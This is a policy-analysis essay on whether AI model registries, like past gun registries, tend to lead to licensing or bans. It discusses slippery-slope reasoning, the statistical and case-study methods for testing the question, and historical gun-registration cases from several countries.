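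A government that knows more can also act more narrowly. Suppose an AI model turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital computers. With a registry that records capabilities, officials could find the three other models that might do the same and call their developers. Without one, they might stop every training run above a certain size until they understood the problem. This is the light early intervention that McKernon and colleagues hope for, but it makes cases harder to count. If officials required a temporary licence for those four models, the case would count as a registry followed by a restriction, even though the registry had prevented a much broader halt. Officials might also choose the broad halt despite having a detailed registry.

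Registration may also satisfy a public that wants the government to do something. After a frightening event, legislators need to pass a law, and a registry is quick to draft and easy to comply with. Once it has passed, they can turn to other matters. Opponents of a ban could take a greater risk by refusing even a registry, since Volokh notes that voters may punish what they see as obstinacy and end up supporting the ban. If registration has this calming effect for AI, the number of licensing bills and hearings should fall after a registry passes. If the number rises, the registry has increased demand for restrictions instead. Any calming effect may also end with the next accident, when supporters of licensing can argue that the country has tried registration and it wasn't enough.

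Finally, a registry can lead its opponents to organise. Volokh suggests that gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and make them better at fighting broader controls. He also points out that people who keep owning guns under a burdensome law are likely to be the most committed. A registry would add little to the strength of the large AI companies, which already have lobbyists, but it could give small developers who release models freely their first common grievance. If the registry were public, an association could use it as a mailing list. Signs of this would be new associations, more spending on lobbying and, most importantly, a licensing bill that failed because of them. A badly run registry could also help opponents by turning people who once supported regulation against it.

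### Blocking the first step

Rizzo and Whitman discuss an objection to all such fears, which is that people can simply refuse the later decision if it is bad. They call this the automaton objection, because the fear seems to treat future decision-makers as machines. But in the voting examples, opponents of a ban can keep refusing it and other members may still outvote them, because the ban has become easier to carry out or more urgent for those members.

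So it can be rational to oppose a registry that one likes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a voter values the registry at 2 and would lose 30 from a ban. She should oppose the registry if

(chance of a ban with the registry − chance without it) × 30 > 2

The registry therefore has to raise the chance of a ban by more than about 7 percentage points before she should vote against it. If a ban has a 20 per cent chance with the registry and a 19 per cent chance without it, the expected loss from the added risk is only 0.3, so she should vote for the registry. Multiplying the whole 20 per cent by 30 would give 6 and wrongly lead her to vote against it. If the registry would lower the chance of a ban from 25 to 20 per cent, she would lose the 2 by blocking it, plus another 1.5 from the higher risk of a ban.

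Hardly any voters can estimate the chance that a registry will lead to later restrictions. Many will look instead at who is proposing it and what else they want, a shortcut that Volokh calls the ad hominem heuristic and defends as reasonable for busy people. This shortcut counts against AI registries, because several of their proposers have written that a registry would help with later regulation. Reassurances may not help much. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh recalls that in 1993 an official of the Princeton health commission denied that there was any slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was concerned with minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The example shows that such a denial doesn't rule out a later ban, though it doesn't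 prove that the rule on machines led to this one.

A registry may fail even when most people agree it is useful, because some of them fear what others would do next. Volokh calls the resulting loss the slippery slope inefficiency. If the fear is wrong, the government goes without a list of whom to call when a model causes harm, and everyone loses whatever protection the registry would have given against a broader and more panicked response. A reliable barrier to the later step would reduce this loss. For guns, Volokh suggested a constitutional right that ruled out confiscation but allowed lighter rules. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later reissue of the article, he adds that the Supreme Court has since held confiscation unconstitutional in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), but that the vote was 5–4 and a future court might overrule the decision.

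Opponents could also replace the slippery slope argument with a more specific one. Hugh LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* holds that even a sound slippery slope argument can always be replaced by another argument, usually a better one. For example, someone who worries that a chip registry would make confiscation easier could object to storing the owners' addresses. Legislators can meet that objection by changing the bill, but they can do little about a general fear of what later legislators might do.

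Evidence from past registries is also hard to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman observe that a persuasive slippery slope argument may prevent the outcome it predicts, because people who believe it refuse the first step. The registries that exist are the ones whose opponents were too weak to block them or not worried enough to try. These cases can overstate the risk that registration leads to restrictions where opponents were weak, since they would probably have lost the next fight too, and understate it where opponents were unworried, since they may have had good reason to be calm.

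## How can one tell whether a registry caused the restriction that followed?

Researchers have to estimate what the same government would have done without a registry, because nobody can observe it. They can use evidence from places that had no registry or records of how officials reached their decision. People who distrust registries usually argue from examples in which a country made owners register something and banned or confiscated it some years later, but even an accurate example doesn't show what would have happened without the registry.

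### How examples mislead

An advocate who starts with famous bans and looks backwards for registries can learn how often a registry preceded those bans, but not how often registries end in bans. Suppose he finds a registry before eight of ten bans. If governments created 10 such registries in all, 80 per cent ended in a ban, but if they created 400, only 2 per cent did. He can't tell which from his examples, because they leave out the registries that no ban followed.

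Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three highly regarded political science studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. For each study, the new conclusions differed from the original ones.

Registries that never led to restrictions are harder to find than those that ended in bans. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes a similar "pro-innovation bias" in research on American state laws, where most studies cover policies that many states adopted. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the sample before looking up what happened to each registry, for instance by listing every registration duty in a country's statute book in 1970.

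A researcher still has to decide which registries belong in the sample. Restrictions will look rare if it includes registries of dogs and limited companies, and common if it consists of registries of weapons and poisons. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that debates about such bias can stall over how to define the outcome and which cases make a fair comparison.

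Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long study. If a technology has a 3 per cent chance of restriction each year, whether or not it has a registry, the chance of at least one restriction grows like this:

within 10 years: 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

within 50 years: 1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

A loose definition, like a long wait, makes it more likely that a restriction will follow registration. If any of five independent rule changes counts as a restriction, and each has a 3 per cent chance a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 78 per cent. Researchers therefore need to fix the time limit and the definition before they look at the cases.

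Finally, officials may create a registry because they have already decided on a ban. A ministry that plans to confiscate a type of chip in 2030 will want to know in 2028 who owns those chips. In that case the plan to confiscate led to the registry, even though the registry came before the confiscation itself. Cabinet minutes or early drafts could reveal this. The registry could still be a cause of the confiscation if ministers would have dropped the plan without a list of owners, because blocking the registry would then have stopped the confiscation.

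### When danger produces both

The following invented example shows how a common cause, in this case danger, can link registries to restrictions. In the example, 20 of 40 technologies have a registry.

| | With a registry | Later restricted | Without a registry | Later restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 12 | 9 (75%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Mild | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 16 | 2 (12.5%) |
| All | 20 | 10 (50%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |

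Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that registration doubles the risk of restriction. But among dangerous technologies the rate is 75 per cent with or without a registry, and among mild ones it is 12.5 per cent with or without one. The totals differ only because 12 of the 20 registered technologies are dangerous, compared with 4 of the 20 unregistered ones:

with a registry: (0.6 × 75%) + (0.4 × 12.5%) = 50%

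without a registry: (0.2 × 75%) + (0.8 × 12.5%) = 25%

If both groups had the same mix as the whole set, 16 dangerous technologies to 24 mild ones, each would have a restriction rate of 37.5 per cent. So the registry does not raise the rate. It helps to predict restriction only because dangerous technologies are more likely to have a registry. Danger is a common cause of both, which statisticians call a confounder.

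Real data would be harder to interpret. The researcher has to rate each technology's danger as people saw it before the registry existed. If he asks experts today, some may call a technology dangerous partly because the government registers it, and sorting by their ratings would then hide a real effect of registration on opinion. The sample is also very small, with only four dangerous technologies that have no registry. If governments had restricted two of them instead of three, the rate would fall from 75 to 50 per cent, and registration would seem to matter. Equal rates also show only that registries make no difference on average, because a registry might have caused one ban and prevented another.

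### Comparing places and times

Danger is hard to rate, so researchers often compare changes over time instead. In a difference-in-differences study, they measure how much an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy, then subtract the change over the same years in places that didn't. For example, if states with an AI registry went from an average of 2 licensing bills a year before it to 6 afterwards, while other states went from 1 to 3, the registry's estimated effect would be 4 minus 2, or 2 extra bills a year.

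(6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2

The estimate is that the registry led to two extra bills a year. Bills are a more useful outcome here than actual restrictions, because neither group would have had any restrictions in the early years, so there would be no trends to compare.

The estimate depends on an assumption called parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates it with the expansion of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Researchers assume that, if no state had expanded the programme, insurance coverage would have changed by the same amount on average in the states that expanded it and the states that didn't. The groups may start from different levels, so the assumption can hold even if the states that register AI developers have always favoured regulation more. But if worry about AI is growing faster in those states, which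 may well be why they passed a registry, that is a serious problem. The result also depends on whether researchers compare absolute or percentage changes. In the example above, the number of bills tripled in both groups, so a researcher who assumed equal percentage growth would find no effect.

It helps to check whether the two groups moved together before the policy, but people may react to a policy before it starts. Legislators who know that a registry is coming, for example, might hold back their licensing bills until they see how it works. Researchers usually say they assume "no anticipation". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that this is trivially true if taken literally, since a future policy cannot change the past. Most researchers mean that the decision to adopt the policy,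 and people's knowledge of it, had no effect before the policy began. A study of a registry should therefore treat the policy as starting when the government announces its decision, which may be years before the first filing. If the groups were diverging before the announcement, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that the cause could be anticipation, different underlying trends or some of each.

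When only one place has the policy, researchers can build an artificial comparison, known as a synthetic control. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. A mixture of 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent Netherlands had almost the same income per head as West Germany over the preceding decades. The gap that opened after 1990 is therefore an estimate of reunification's effect on West German incomes.

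A synthetic New York would need to be an average of other states that closely matched New York's record on technology bills for many years before its AI law. None of those states could have a similar registry. A suitable average might not exist, since an average of other states can't match a state that is at the extreme, as California surely is for its number of AI companies.

To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, researchers also calculate one for each comparison place as if it had adopted the policy. With nine comparison states, even if New York's gap were the largest of the ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 10, above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) notes that many of the best-known applications have one treated place and few comparisons. According to *Causal Models for Longitudinal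 and Panel Data* (2023), statisticians have not fully settled how to draw conclusions in this situation.

Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, is better suited to studying when a restriction arrives. Each place counts as at risk every year until it adopts a restriction or the study ends. If places with registries had 6 restrictions in 120 years of combined observation, and places without them had 6 in 300, the yearly rates would be 5 per cent and 2 per cent. A state that introduces a registry after eight years and a licensing requirement four years later contributes eight years without a registry and four with one. Counting all twelve as registry years would understate the rate of restriction after registration.

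This method also requires good measures of danger and politics, and a good number of restrictions. To test how many, Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted and repeated the analysis for each policy as more states adopted it. The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially when fewer than about 20 states had adopted the policy, and estimates gained and lost statistical significance even after that. Mallinson and a colleague had found that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, but the pattern disappeared once they had more years of data.

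### Evidence from inside one case

When there are too few cases for statistics, a researcher can examine one case closely and work out what the files should contain if each explanation were true. Political scientists call this process tracing. The Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* describes several tests for such evidence. In a hoop test, failing to find the evidence rules out the explanation, but finding it isn't proof. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence is enough to support the explanation, although other causes may have contributed, and failing to find it weakens the explanation only somewhat.

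Suppose a historian initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a registry helped to cause a ban by making it cheaper to enforce. She looks for two pieces of evidence, and the probabilities in the second and third columns are her guesses.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the registry helped | Chance if it didn't | Her belief if she finds it | Her belief if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had a usable list, or expected one, when they chose the ban | 100% | 80% | 35% | 0% |
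| A memo recommends the ban because the list makes it enforceable | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

The 90 per cent comes from Bayes' rule:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.90

The usable list is a hoop test. Its absence would rule out this mechanism, but finding one raises her estimate only from 30 to 35 per cent, because officials often have a list whether or not it influences them. The memo is close to a smoking gun because officials would rarely write it if the registry had played no part. Without the memo, her estimate is still 21 per cent, since officials often don't write down their reasons and papers go missing from archives.

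The evidence an explanation requires depends on the mechanism it proposes. If the registry mattered because its passage showed that the technology industry could lose a vote, it could have had that effect without producing a usable list, and the relevant evidence would be what wavering legislators said after the vote. Evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others would be ideal, but it is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Two explanations can also both be true, for instance when an accident made a ban popular and a registry made it affordable to enforce.

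### What a causal registry should leave behind

Each way a registry could lead to a restriction would leave evidence, and researchers can look for the same kinds of evidence in every case, whether the registry covers guns or AI models.

| Trace | Where to look | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The registry came before any plan for the restriction | Dated drafts, minutes, election manifestos | Growing danger produced both |
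| Drafters of the restriction used the registry's data or copied its definitions | Impact assessments, the text of the law | Drafters borrow whatever is at hand |
| Legislators changed sides because the registry existed, worked or failed | Debates, votes, interviews | They had other reasons and cited the registry afterwards |
| Officials took names from the registry to decide whom to restrict | Letters to owners, orders to inspectors | Another list would have done as well |
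| Officials got more compliance from registered owners than from others | Seizure and prosecution records | Law-abiding owners register and also obey bans |
| The registry's staff sought or gained the power to refuse an entry | Budget requests, testimony, amendments | Ministers wanted that power anyway |
| A similar place had the same scare but no registry, and restricted later, less or never | Neighbouring states or countries | The places differed in some other way |

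Letters to owners and seizure records show that the registry helped officials carry out a restriction, but not that it helped cause the restriction, because police who have been told to collect a banned weapon will use any list they can get. Evidence from before the decision is a better guide to the cause. If legislators asked for an estimate of enforcement costs, and the estimate was low because of the registry, it probably affected at least some votes. A legislator's own explanation is weaker evidence, unless he gave it in private or against his own interests.

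Registries that prevent restrictions should leave evidence too. The sponsor of a licensing bill might withdraw it and cite reassuring filings, or officials might use the registry to halt a few models instead of all large ones. A researcher who looks only for signs of harm will miss this evidence. She should also look for cases in which officials had a registry and ignored it, since these count against the explanation that registries lead to restrictions by making them cheaper to enforce.

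### The missing study

No published study seems to have tested statistically whether registration makes a later licence or ban more likely, even for guns, where the claim is most familiar. Volokh, who restated his case on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how registration could lead to restrictions but does not count what followed past registries.

The closest model for such a test is Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), a study of whether local smoking restrictions made American states more likely to pass their own. Local laws could make state laws more likely by showing that the policy worked and was popular (a snowball effect), or less likely by satisfying the people who cared most (a pressure valve). Critics and supporters of AI registries disagree in much the same way about whether a first rule increases or reduces demand for the next one.

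Shipan and Volden covered three kinds of antismoking law between 1975 and 2000, in all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 residents. They found no clear average effect of local laws on state laws, but the effects were opposite in different states. Where state legislators received no salary, the estimated chance that the state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year fell from 4 per cent to nearly zero as the share of its population covered by local laws rose from zero to half. Where legislators earned $70,000, it rose from under 2 per cent to more than 16 per cent. Shipan and Volden think that full-time legislators with large staffs learn more from local experiments. Local laws were also more likely to lead to state laws where health groups were influential, although that evidence was weaker.

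The study tests the claim about registries only indirectly, because it follows similar rules from cities to states, not a mild rule that becomes strict. But it shows why a single average across states could mislead. An AI registry might lead to licensing in a state with a busy legislature and a strong AI safety lobby, but reduce the pressure for restrictions in a state with neither.

Research on climate policy comes closer to the move from mild to strict rules. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They write that the idea of tightening climate policy step by step had become influential without much evidence beyond selected policies, sectors and countries, and they found consistent sequences of policies leading towards carbon pricing. Such a consistent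 order could arise because early policies prepare the way for later ones, or because governments do the easy things first and the hard things later as concern about the climate grows. A study that found registration before licensing in country after country would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Comparing American states

A feasible study of AI would compare American states, since New York requires large developers to register and many other states don't. For each state and year from 2023 onwards, researchers would record the level of control on the five-level scale. The main outcome would be a move to licensing, a cap or a ban within ten years of the registry law passing. Researchers could also count licensing bills and committee votes, which would provide data much sooner.

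The best comparison states would be those where a registration bill nearly became law but failed, for instance because the governor vetoed it or the session ended before the final vote. Legislators there were presumably about as worried about AI as those in states that enacted one. The researchers would also record how many AI companies each state has, which party controls it, how well it pays its legislators and how strictly it regulates other technologies. As a check, they could test whether states with AI registries also go on to adopt stricter rules on something unrelated, such as vaping. If so, these are probably just states that regulate a lot.

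Comparing states is less reliable because they influence one another. Legislators in Ohio could read about New York's experience and copy or avoid it. Congress could also override all of the state laws at once. A frightening national incident would complicate the comparison less, because it would reach every state in the same year. Researchers could then see whether states with registries reacted more harshly than states without them.

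The largest problem would be the number of cases. Imagine that three states have registries, that any state without one has a 10 per cent chance of restricting AI within ten years, and that a registry would double this to 20 per cent. If states decide independently, the chance that at least one of the three passes a restriction is:

if registries double the risk: 1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

if registries have no effect: 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

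So even if registries double the risk, there is a 51 per cent chance that none of the three states restricts anything, and supporters would then say that the fears were baseless. If registries have no effect, there is still a 27 per cent chance that critics can point to a state where a restriction followed. After ten years, someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely should have moved only to about 64 per cent for the doubling theory if there had been at least one restriction, or to about 41 per cent if there had been none.

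Standard statistical tests can make such weak evidence look strong. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a policy with no effect and compared the places that had it with 100 places that didn't. A common test that should find a false effect 5 per cent of the time found one 84 per cent of the time when one place had the policy, 35 per cent with two, 22 per cent with three and 15 per cent with five. Researchers cannot tell from a single place how much its outcome would have varied by chance, and the test wrongly treats this variation as zero. Adding comparison places doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the number of places with the policy, not their share of the total.

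Other methods can control the false alarms, but they require stronger assumptions. For instance, researchers might assume that New York's politics vary from year to year about as much as other states' do, and use those states to estimate the variation. Some methods designed for studying only a few places avoid this assumption, but they may miss a real effect.

Mallinson and Jansa say AI laws are worth studying from the beginning, as long as researchers don't generalize from the first few states. Researchers could learn more from a few states by interviewing legislators before a registry has received many filings. They would ask how each legislator would vote on a licensing bill and why, ask the same questions of legislators in states where registration nearly passed, and interview both groups again some years later.

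## What happened after guns were registered?

Many Americans expect gun registration to end in confiscation. Charlton Heston, the actor and later president of the National Rifle Association (NRA), used to tell rallies, "First comes registration, then confiscation." *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (Harcourt, 2004) cites a finding that about 57 per cent of Americans believed handgun registration would lead to confiscation.

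Several governments have banned guns that they had earlier required people to register. Most of them had also required a permit that officials could refuse, so their systems started at level 3 on the five-level scale. These cases are therefore better evidence of how licensing turns into a ban than of how registration alone turns into licensing.

### New York City's rifles

In 1967 Mayor John Lindsay signed an ordinance that required rifle and shotgun owners in New York City to register their guns by make, model and serial number, and to buy a $3 permit to possess them. The bill's sponsor promised that the fee would never rise, but by 2000 it was $55. A *New York Times* editorial assured owners that the purpose was to control dangerous weapons, not to prohibit them. These details come from *Firearms Registration* (2000), published by NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, which opposed the ordinance.

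NRA-ILA also quotes Vincent Broderick, a former police commissioner, who told a council committee in October 1967 that nobody should have a right to own a gun in the city. Broderick was complaining that the bill was based on the opposite assumption. His testimony shows that some influential people already wanted a much stricter law, but not that the bill's drafters had one in mind.

The stricter law came 24 years later, on 30 July 1991, when the City Council, at Mayor David Dinkins's request, banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns with military features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. The law made no exception for people who already owned such guns, according to Raggi (1995), the federal judge who rejected the gun clubs' constitutional challenge in *Richmond Boro Gun Club, Inc. v. City of New York*. In January 1992 the police commissioner told permit holders that they had until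 18 April to comply.

The ban was designed to use the permit and registration records. New York City's administrative code requires the commissioner to write to every permit holder whose gun he "reasonably believes" to be an assault weapon. The code also treats registered owners better than others. Owners with a permit and a registration certificate had ninety days to surrender the gun or take it out of the city. Those without them had to surrender it for destruction, but avoided prosecution if they did so peaceably.

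According to NRA-ILA, the police wrote to 2,340 people and later reported that 2,615 of their 3,360 guns, or 78 per cent, had left the city. The NRA is the only source for these figures. Owners had to return a sworn statement about what they had done, and a police official said that the department was taking them at their word for the time being. One man on Staten Island announced that he would not comply, and the police raided his home, arrested him and seized his guns. The police might well have acted on his announcement even without a registry.

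It is harder to tell whether the registry helped to get the ban passed. Raggi describes the council's hearing in June 1991, where Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, said that the city had recorded 2,250 homicides in a year, its highest number ever, and that 69 per cent involved a gun. Most of those guns were handguns, but he warned that drug dealers and gangs were buying more powerful weapons. The Bronx district attorney said raids on a drug ring had turned up seven assault weapons. Federal approvals for importing assault-type rifles had also risen, from about 4,000 in 1985 and 1986 to about 39,000 in 1987.

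None of this evidence came from the registry, and drug dealers had presumably not registered their guns. NRA-ILA reports that the police commissioner, who supported the ban, testified that nobody had used a registered assault weapon in a violent crime in the city. The council banned them anyway. This suggests that reassuring information may not keep legislators from going further, at least when the frightening cases are all outside the registry.

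Raggi lists similar laws in Denver, Cleveland and Rochester, and Congress passed a national one in 1994 without any federal list of ordinary rifle owners. So fear of these guns alone could lead to a ban. Unlike New York's law, however, the national law let people keep the assault weapons they already owned. Perhaps New York's council was willing to ban guns people already owned because it knew where many of them were. Cleveland also banned possession, which weakens this explanation unless Cleveland had a usable list too. Committee papers from 1991 might show whether a councillor or official made this argument.

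The police were still using the registration records decades later. Reason's *NYPD to Registered Long Gun Owners* (2013) reports that in 2013 the police wrote to owners of rifles and shotguns that held more than five rounds and told them to surrender the guns, modify them or take them out of the city. Reason attributes the limit to a 2010 law, but the 1991 law had already banned magazines of more than five rounds for rifles and shotguns, so the letters were at least partly enforcing a 22-year-old rule.

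### Freezes that spared registered owners

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after the gang shootings of the Prohibition years. The Act put a $200 tax on making or transferring a machine gun and required owners to register the machine guns they already had. An early draft also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress removed them.

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish someone for failing to register an illegal gun if registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress rewrote the Act later that year, and the new text barred any transfer that the Treasury had not approved, so machine guns had reached level 3 by then at the latest. The flaw in the registry did lead legislators to revise the law, although the demand for gun control in 1968, the year of the King and Kennedy assassinations, had other causes.

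In May 1986 the Firearm Owners Protection Act closed the registry to new civilian machine guns. William Hughes, a congressman from New Jersey, added this provision late in the debate, and not in response to a massacre. The bill mostly loosened gun laws and also forbade officials to build a federal registry of ordinary guns. People who had lawfully registered a machine gun before the cut-off could keep it or sell it to another approved buyer. The federal government did not confiscate these guns, though it knew who owned them after 52 years of registration.

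The registry made the distinction between old and new guns easy to enforce, because an entry was good proof that an owner qualified for the exemption. But Congress could make such a distinction without a registry, as it did for assault weapons in 1994. That law expired as scheduled in 2004, while the machine-gun freeze had no expiry date.

Canada followed a similar course with handguns, which owners have had to register since 1934. In 1995 Parliament passed a law that banned many short-barrelled and small-calibre handguns but let registered owners keep theirs. The government announced a freeze on handgun sales and transfers in May 2022, two years after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia and days after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. From 21 October 2022 individuals could no longer buy, sell or transfer handguns within Canada, with a few exceptions, though they could keep the ones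 they had. Officials already had to approve a registration transfer for each handgun sale, so they could enforce the freeze by refusing.

The freeze would have been much harder to run without the registration system. But it came 88 years after registration began in 1934, and the registry can't explain why the government acted in 2022 rather than decades earlier.

### Bans after a massacre

In 1920, British ministers were worried about revolution and about the guns left over from the First World War. The Firearms Act of that year required a police certificate for rifles and pistols, and the police could refuse anyone who lacked a good reason to own a gun. By this report's definitions, the Act was a licensing system from the start, and it also created a registry.

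Two massacres in Britain led to bans. In 1987 Michael Ryan killed 16 people in Hungerford, and Parliament banned most semi-automatic rifles the following year. In March 1996 Thomas Hamilton killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane. One Act in 1997 banned handguns above .22 calibre, and a second, passed after a change of government, banned nearly all the rest. Owners surrendered about 162,000 handguns in return for compensation, and the police could check these guns against the owners' certificates.

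Both killers had held their guns legally. Hamilton's local police had a record of his weapons, and a detective had recommended in 1991 that the force revoke his certificate. Voters could reasonably conclude that permits had failed and that a ban should be tried next. This resembles Volokh's argument that a failed first rule can create demand for a harsher one, although here the list was accurate and the failure was the decision to let Hamilton keep his certificate.

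The handgun ban did not extend to Northern Ireland, where the police also held certificates for every lawful handgun. The two places had equally usable lists, and only one had a ban. (Northern Ireland was not a fair comparison in other respects, since the police there allowed some people under threat from paramilitaries to carry a pistol for protection.)

Australian states had registered handguns for decades when a student shot two people dead at Monash University in October 2002. The federal and state governments then agreed to ban many easily concealed and larger-calibre handguns, and in 2003 they bought back nearly 70,000.

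### Banning guns without a list

A country can ban guns without knowing who has them, as New Zealand did. Its Arms Act 1983 replaced the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns with a licence for the owner. After a massacre at Aramoana in 1990, the police began registering "military-style" semi-automatics, but they did not register most other semi-automatics.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and killed 51 people. New Zealand's Parliament voted by 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatics 26 days later, on 10 April. The lack of a gun registry did not slow Parliament down, but when owners later gave up around 60,000 guns in a buyback, nobody could say what share of the total that was. The government then decided to register all guns. The registry opened in June 2023, four years after the ban, so if either measure led to the other, the ban led to the registry.

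Australia's federal and state ministers agreed at the same time to register every gun and to ban most civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. They did so 12 days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania on 28 April 1996. Some states had already registered rifles, and others, including Tasmania and Queensland, had not. All of them adopted the ban, and the governments bought back about 650,000 guns. Prime Minister John Howard pressed every state into the same agreement, so these can't be treated as eight independent decisions. But he evidently did not think that states without registries had to build them before he could ask for a ban.

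Canada banned about 1,500 models of gun in May 2020, after the Nova Scotia shooting. Owners had to register the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, but outside Quebec they had not had to register the Ruger Mini-14, another semi-automatic, since 2012. The government banned both by the same order, so it did not regard a registry as a condition for a ban. It then extended an amnesty for owners several times while it worked out how to collect the guns.

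### Registries that ended or stayed as they were

Canada had once kept a record of the Mini-14s as well. In 1989 a man used one to murder 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal, and in 1995 Parliament voted to extend registration from handguns and other restricted weapons to ordinary rifles and shotguns. Owners began registering them in December 1998. The government had first told Parliament that the programme would cost C$2 million after fees, but in 2002 the Auditor General reported that it would cost more than C$1 billion.

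Farmers and hunters resented the registry, and Conservative politicians campaigned against it for years. A Conservative government abolished it in April 2012, with an Act that also ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep the data on its residents, lost five to four in the Supreme Court in 2015, and then built its own registry.

A large registry can provoke so much opposition that it is abolished, which is one way registration might prevent later restrictions. In this case it only delayed them, and a later government banned some of the same rifles eight years after the registry was abolished. The registry's opponents had made that ban harder to carry out but had not stopped it, as we would expect if bans mostly result from frightening events and registries mostly help enforce them.

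Hawaii has registered guns since before it became a state in 1959, and its police must also issue a permit before anyone acquires one. In 1992 it banned the sale of "assault pistols" but let existing owners keep theirs. Ordinary handguns and hunting rifles remained legal throughout. Hawaii's experience shows that a state can keep a nearly complete list of gun owners for two generations without confiscating their guns. A constitutional right to own guns and a large number of voters who hunt may explain this better than the design of the registry does.

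### German gun records and the Nazis

The NRA has also linked registration to the Holocaust. Wayne LaPierre, its chief executive, wrote in 1994 that the Nazis used registration lists to identify gun owners. Other campaigners quote Hitler as celebrating "full gun registration" in a 1935 speech. Harcourt, a law professor, found 115 news items that mention the quotation and concludes that it is probably a fraud, because nobody has been able to produce the original.

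He then compared the texts of the German gun laws. In January 1919, after losing the First World War, Germany ordered its citizens to surrender all guns. In 1928 it replaced this ban with a strict system of permits. The Nazi law of March 1938 loosened the system again for most people:

- Buyers no longer needed a permit for rifles, shotguns or ammunition, only for handguns.
- The minimum age for buying a gun fell from 20 to 18.
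- A permit to carry a gun lasted three years instead of one.
- Holders of an annual hunting licence, and more officials and Nazi party members, no longer needed a permit to acquire handguns.

The same law barred Jews from manufacturing guns, and a regulation of 11 November 1938 forbade them to own any weapon. Harcourt thinks it absurd to ask whether a regime that was disarming and murdering Jews was for or against gun control. If forced to answer, he would say the regime wanted less gun control than its predecessor for the Germans it trusted. He offers this as a preliminary reading of the statutes and asks historians to study the subject. An essay published by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, dismisses this kind of argument as revisionism.

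The better reply to Harcourt came from Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who litigates for gun owners and had written the main article that Harcourt was criticising. *Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety* (Halbrook, 2009) describes three arrest reports that he found in Berlin's state archive. One concerns Alfred Flatow, a Jewish gymnast who had won gold medals for Germany at the 1896 Olympics. On 4 October 1938 the police arrested him for possessing a revolver, two pocket pistols and other weapons. A note on the form records that he had registered them at a police station on 26 January 1932. The police left blank the space for the law he had broken and handed him over to the Gestapo. He starved to death in the Theresienstadt concentration camp in 1942.

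Julius Ignatz Gold's report has the same date and cites his February 1932 registration of a pistol. The third man, Alois Adler, had hidden his hunting gun with a friend. His report does not mention registration, and Halbrook suggests that the police could have learned of the gun from the records, a house search or an informer.

These registrations began under an emergency decree of December 1931, when the democratic Weimar government was trying to stop street fighting between Nazis and Communists. The decree let the German states make owners register their guns. The same decree let the police confiscate weapons wherever public order required it, so the power to confiscate did not develop out of the registry. In early 1932 the interior minister, Joseph Wirth, warned the states to store the lists securely so that "radical elements" could not seize them during local disturbances. A year later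 the Nazis took power and gained control of the lists.

Halbrook has shown that the police consulted registration records when they disarmed Jews in Berlin. A 1960s Library of Congress study, which concentrated on the countries Germany occupied, had found no reference to such use. Halbrook has not quite shown that the records led the police to Flatow and Gold, because the reports give the police station as the scene of both offences. He infers that the two men were queuing there to surrender their guns, as Berlin's police president had ordered. An officer may have looked up the registrations only after they arrived, though it is reasonable to guess that the police had used the lists beforehand.

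The regime had other lists. The Washington Times (2013), in a review of Halbrook's later book, reports that in 1933 Hermann Göring ordered regional governments in Prussia to send in lists of firearms licence holders. That April, the police president of Breslau revoked the permits of all the city's Jews. The 1928 law had also required gun dealers to record every buyer's name and address in books that the police inspected. Without the 1932 registrations, the Nazis would have missed some guns, but they would still have had the licences, the dealers' books and the power to search any Jewish home.

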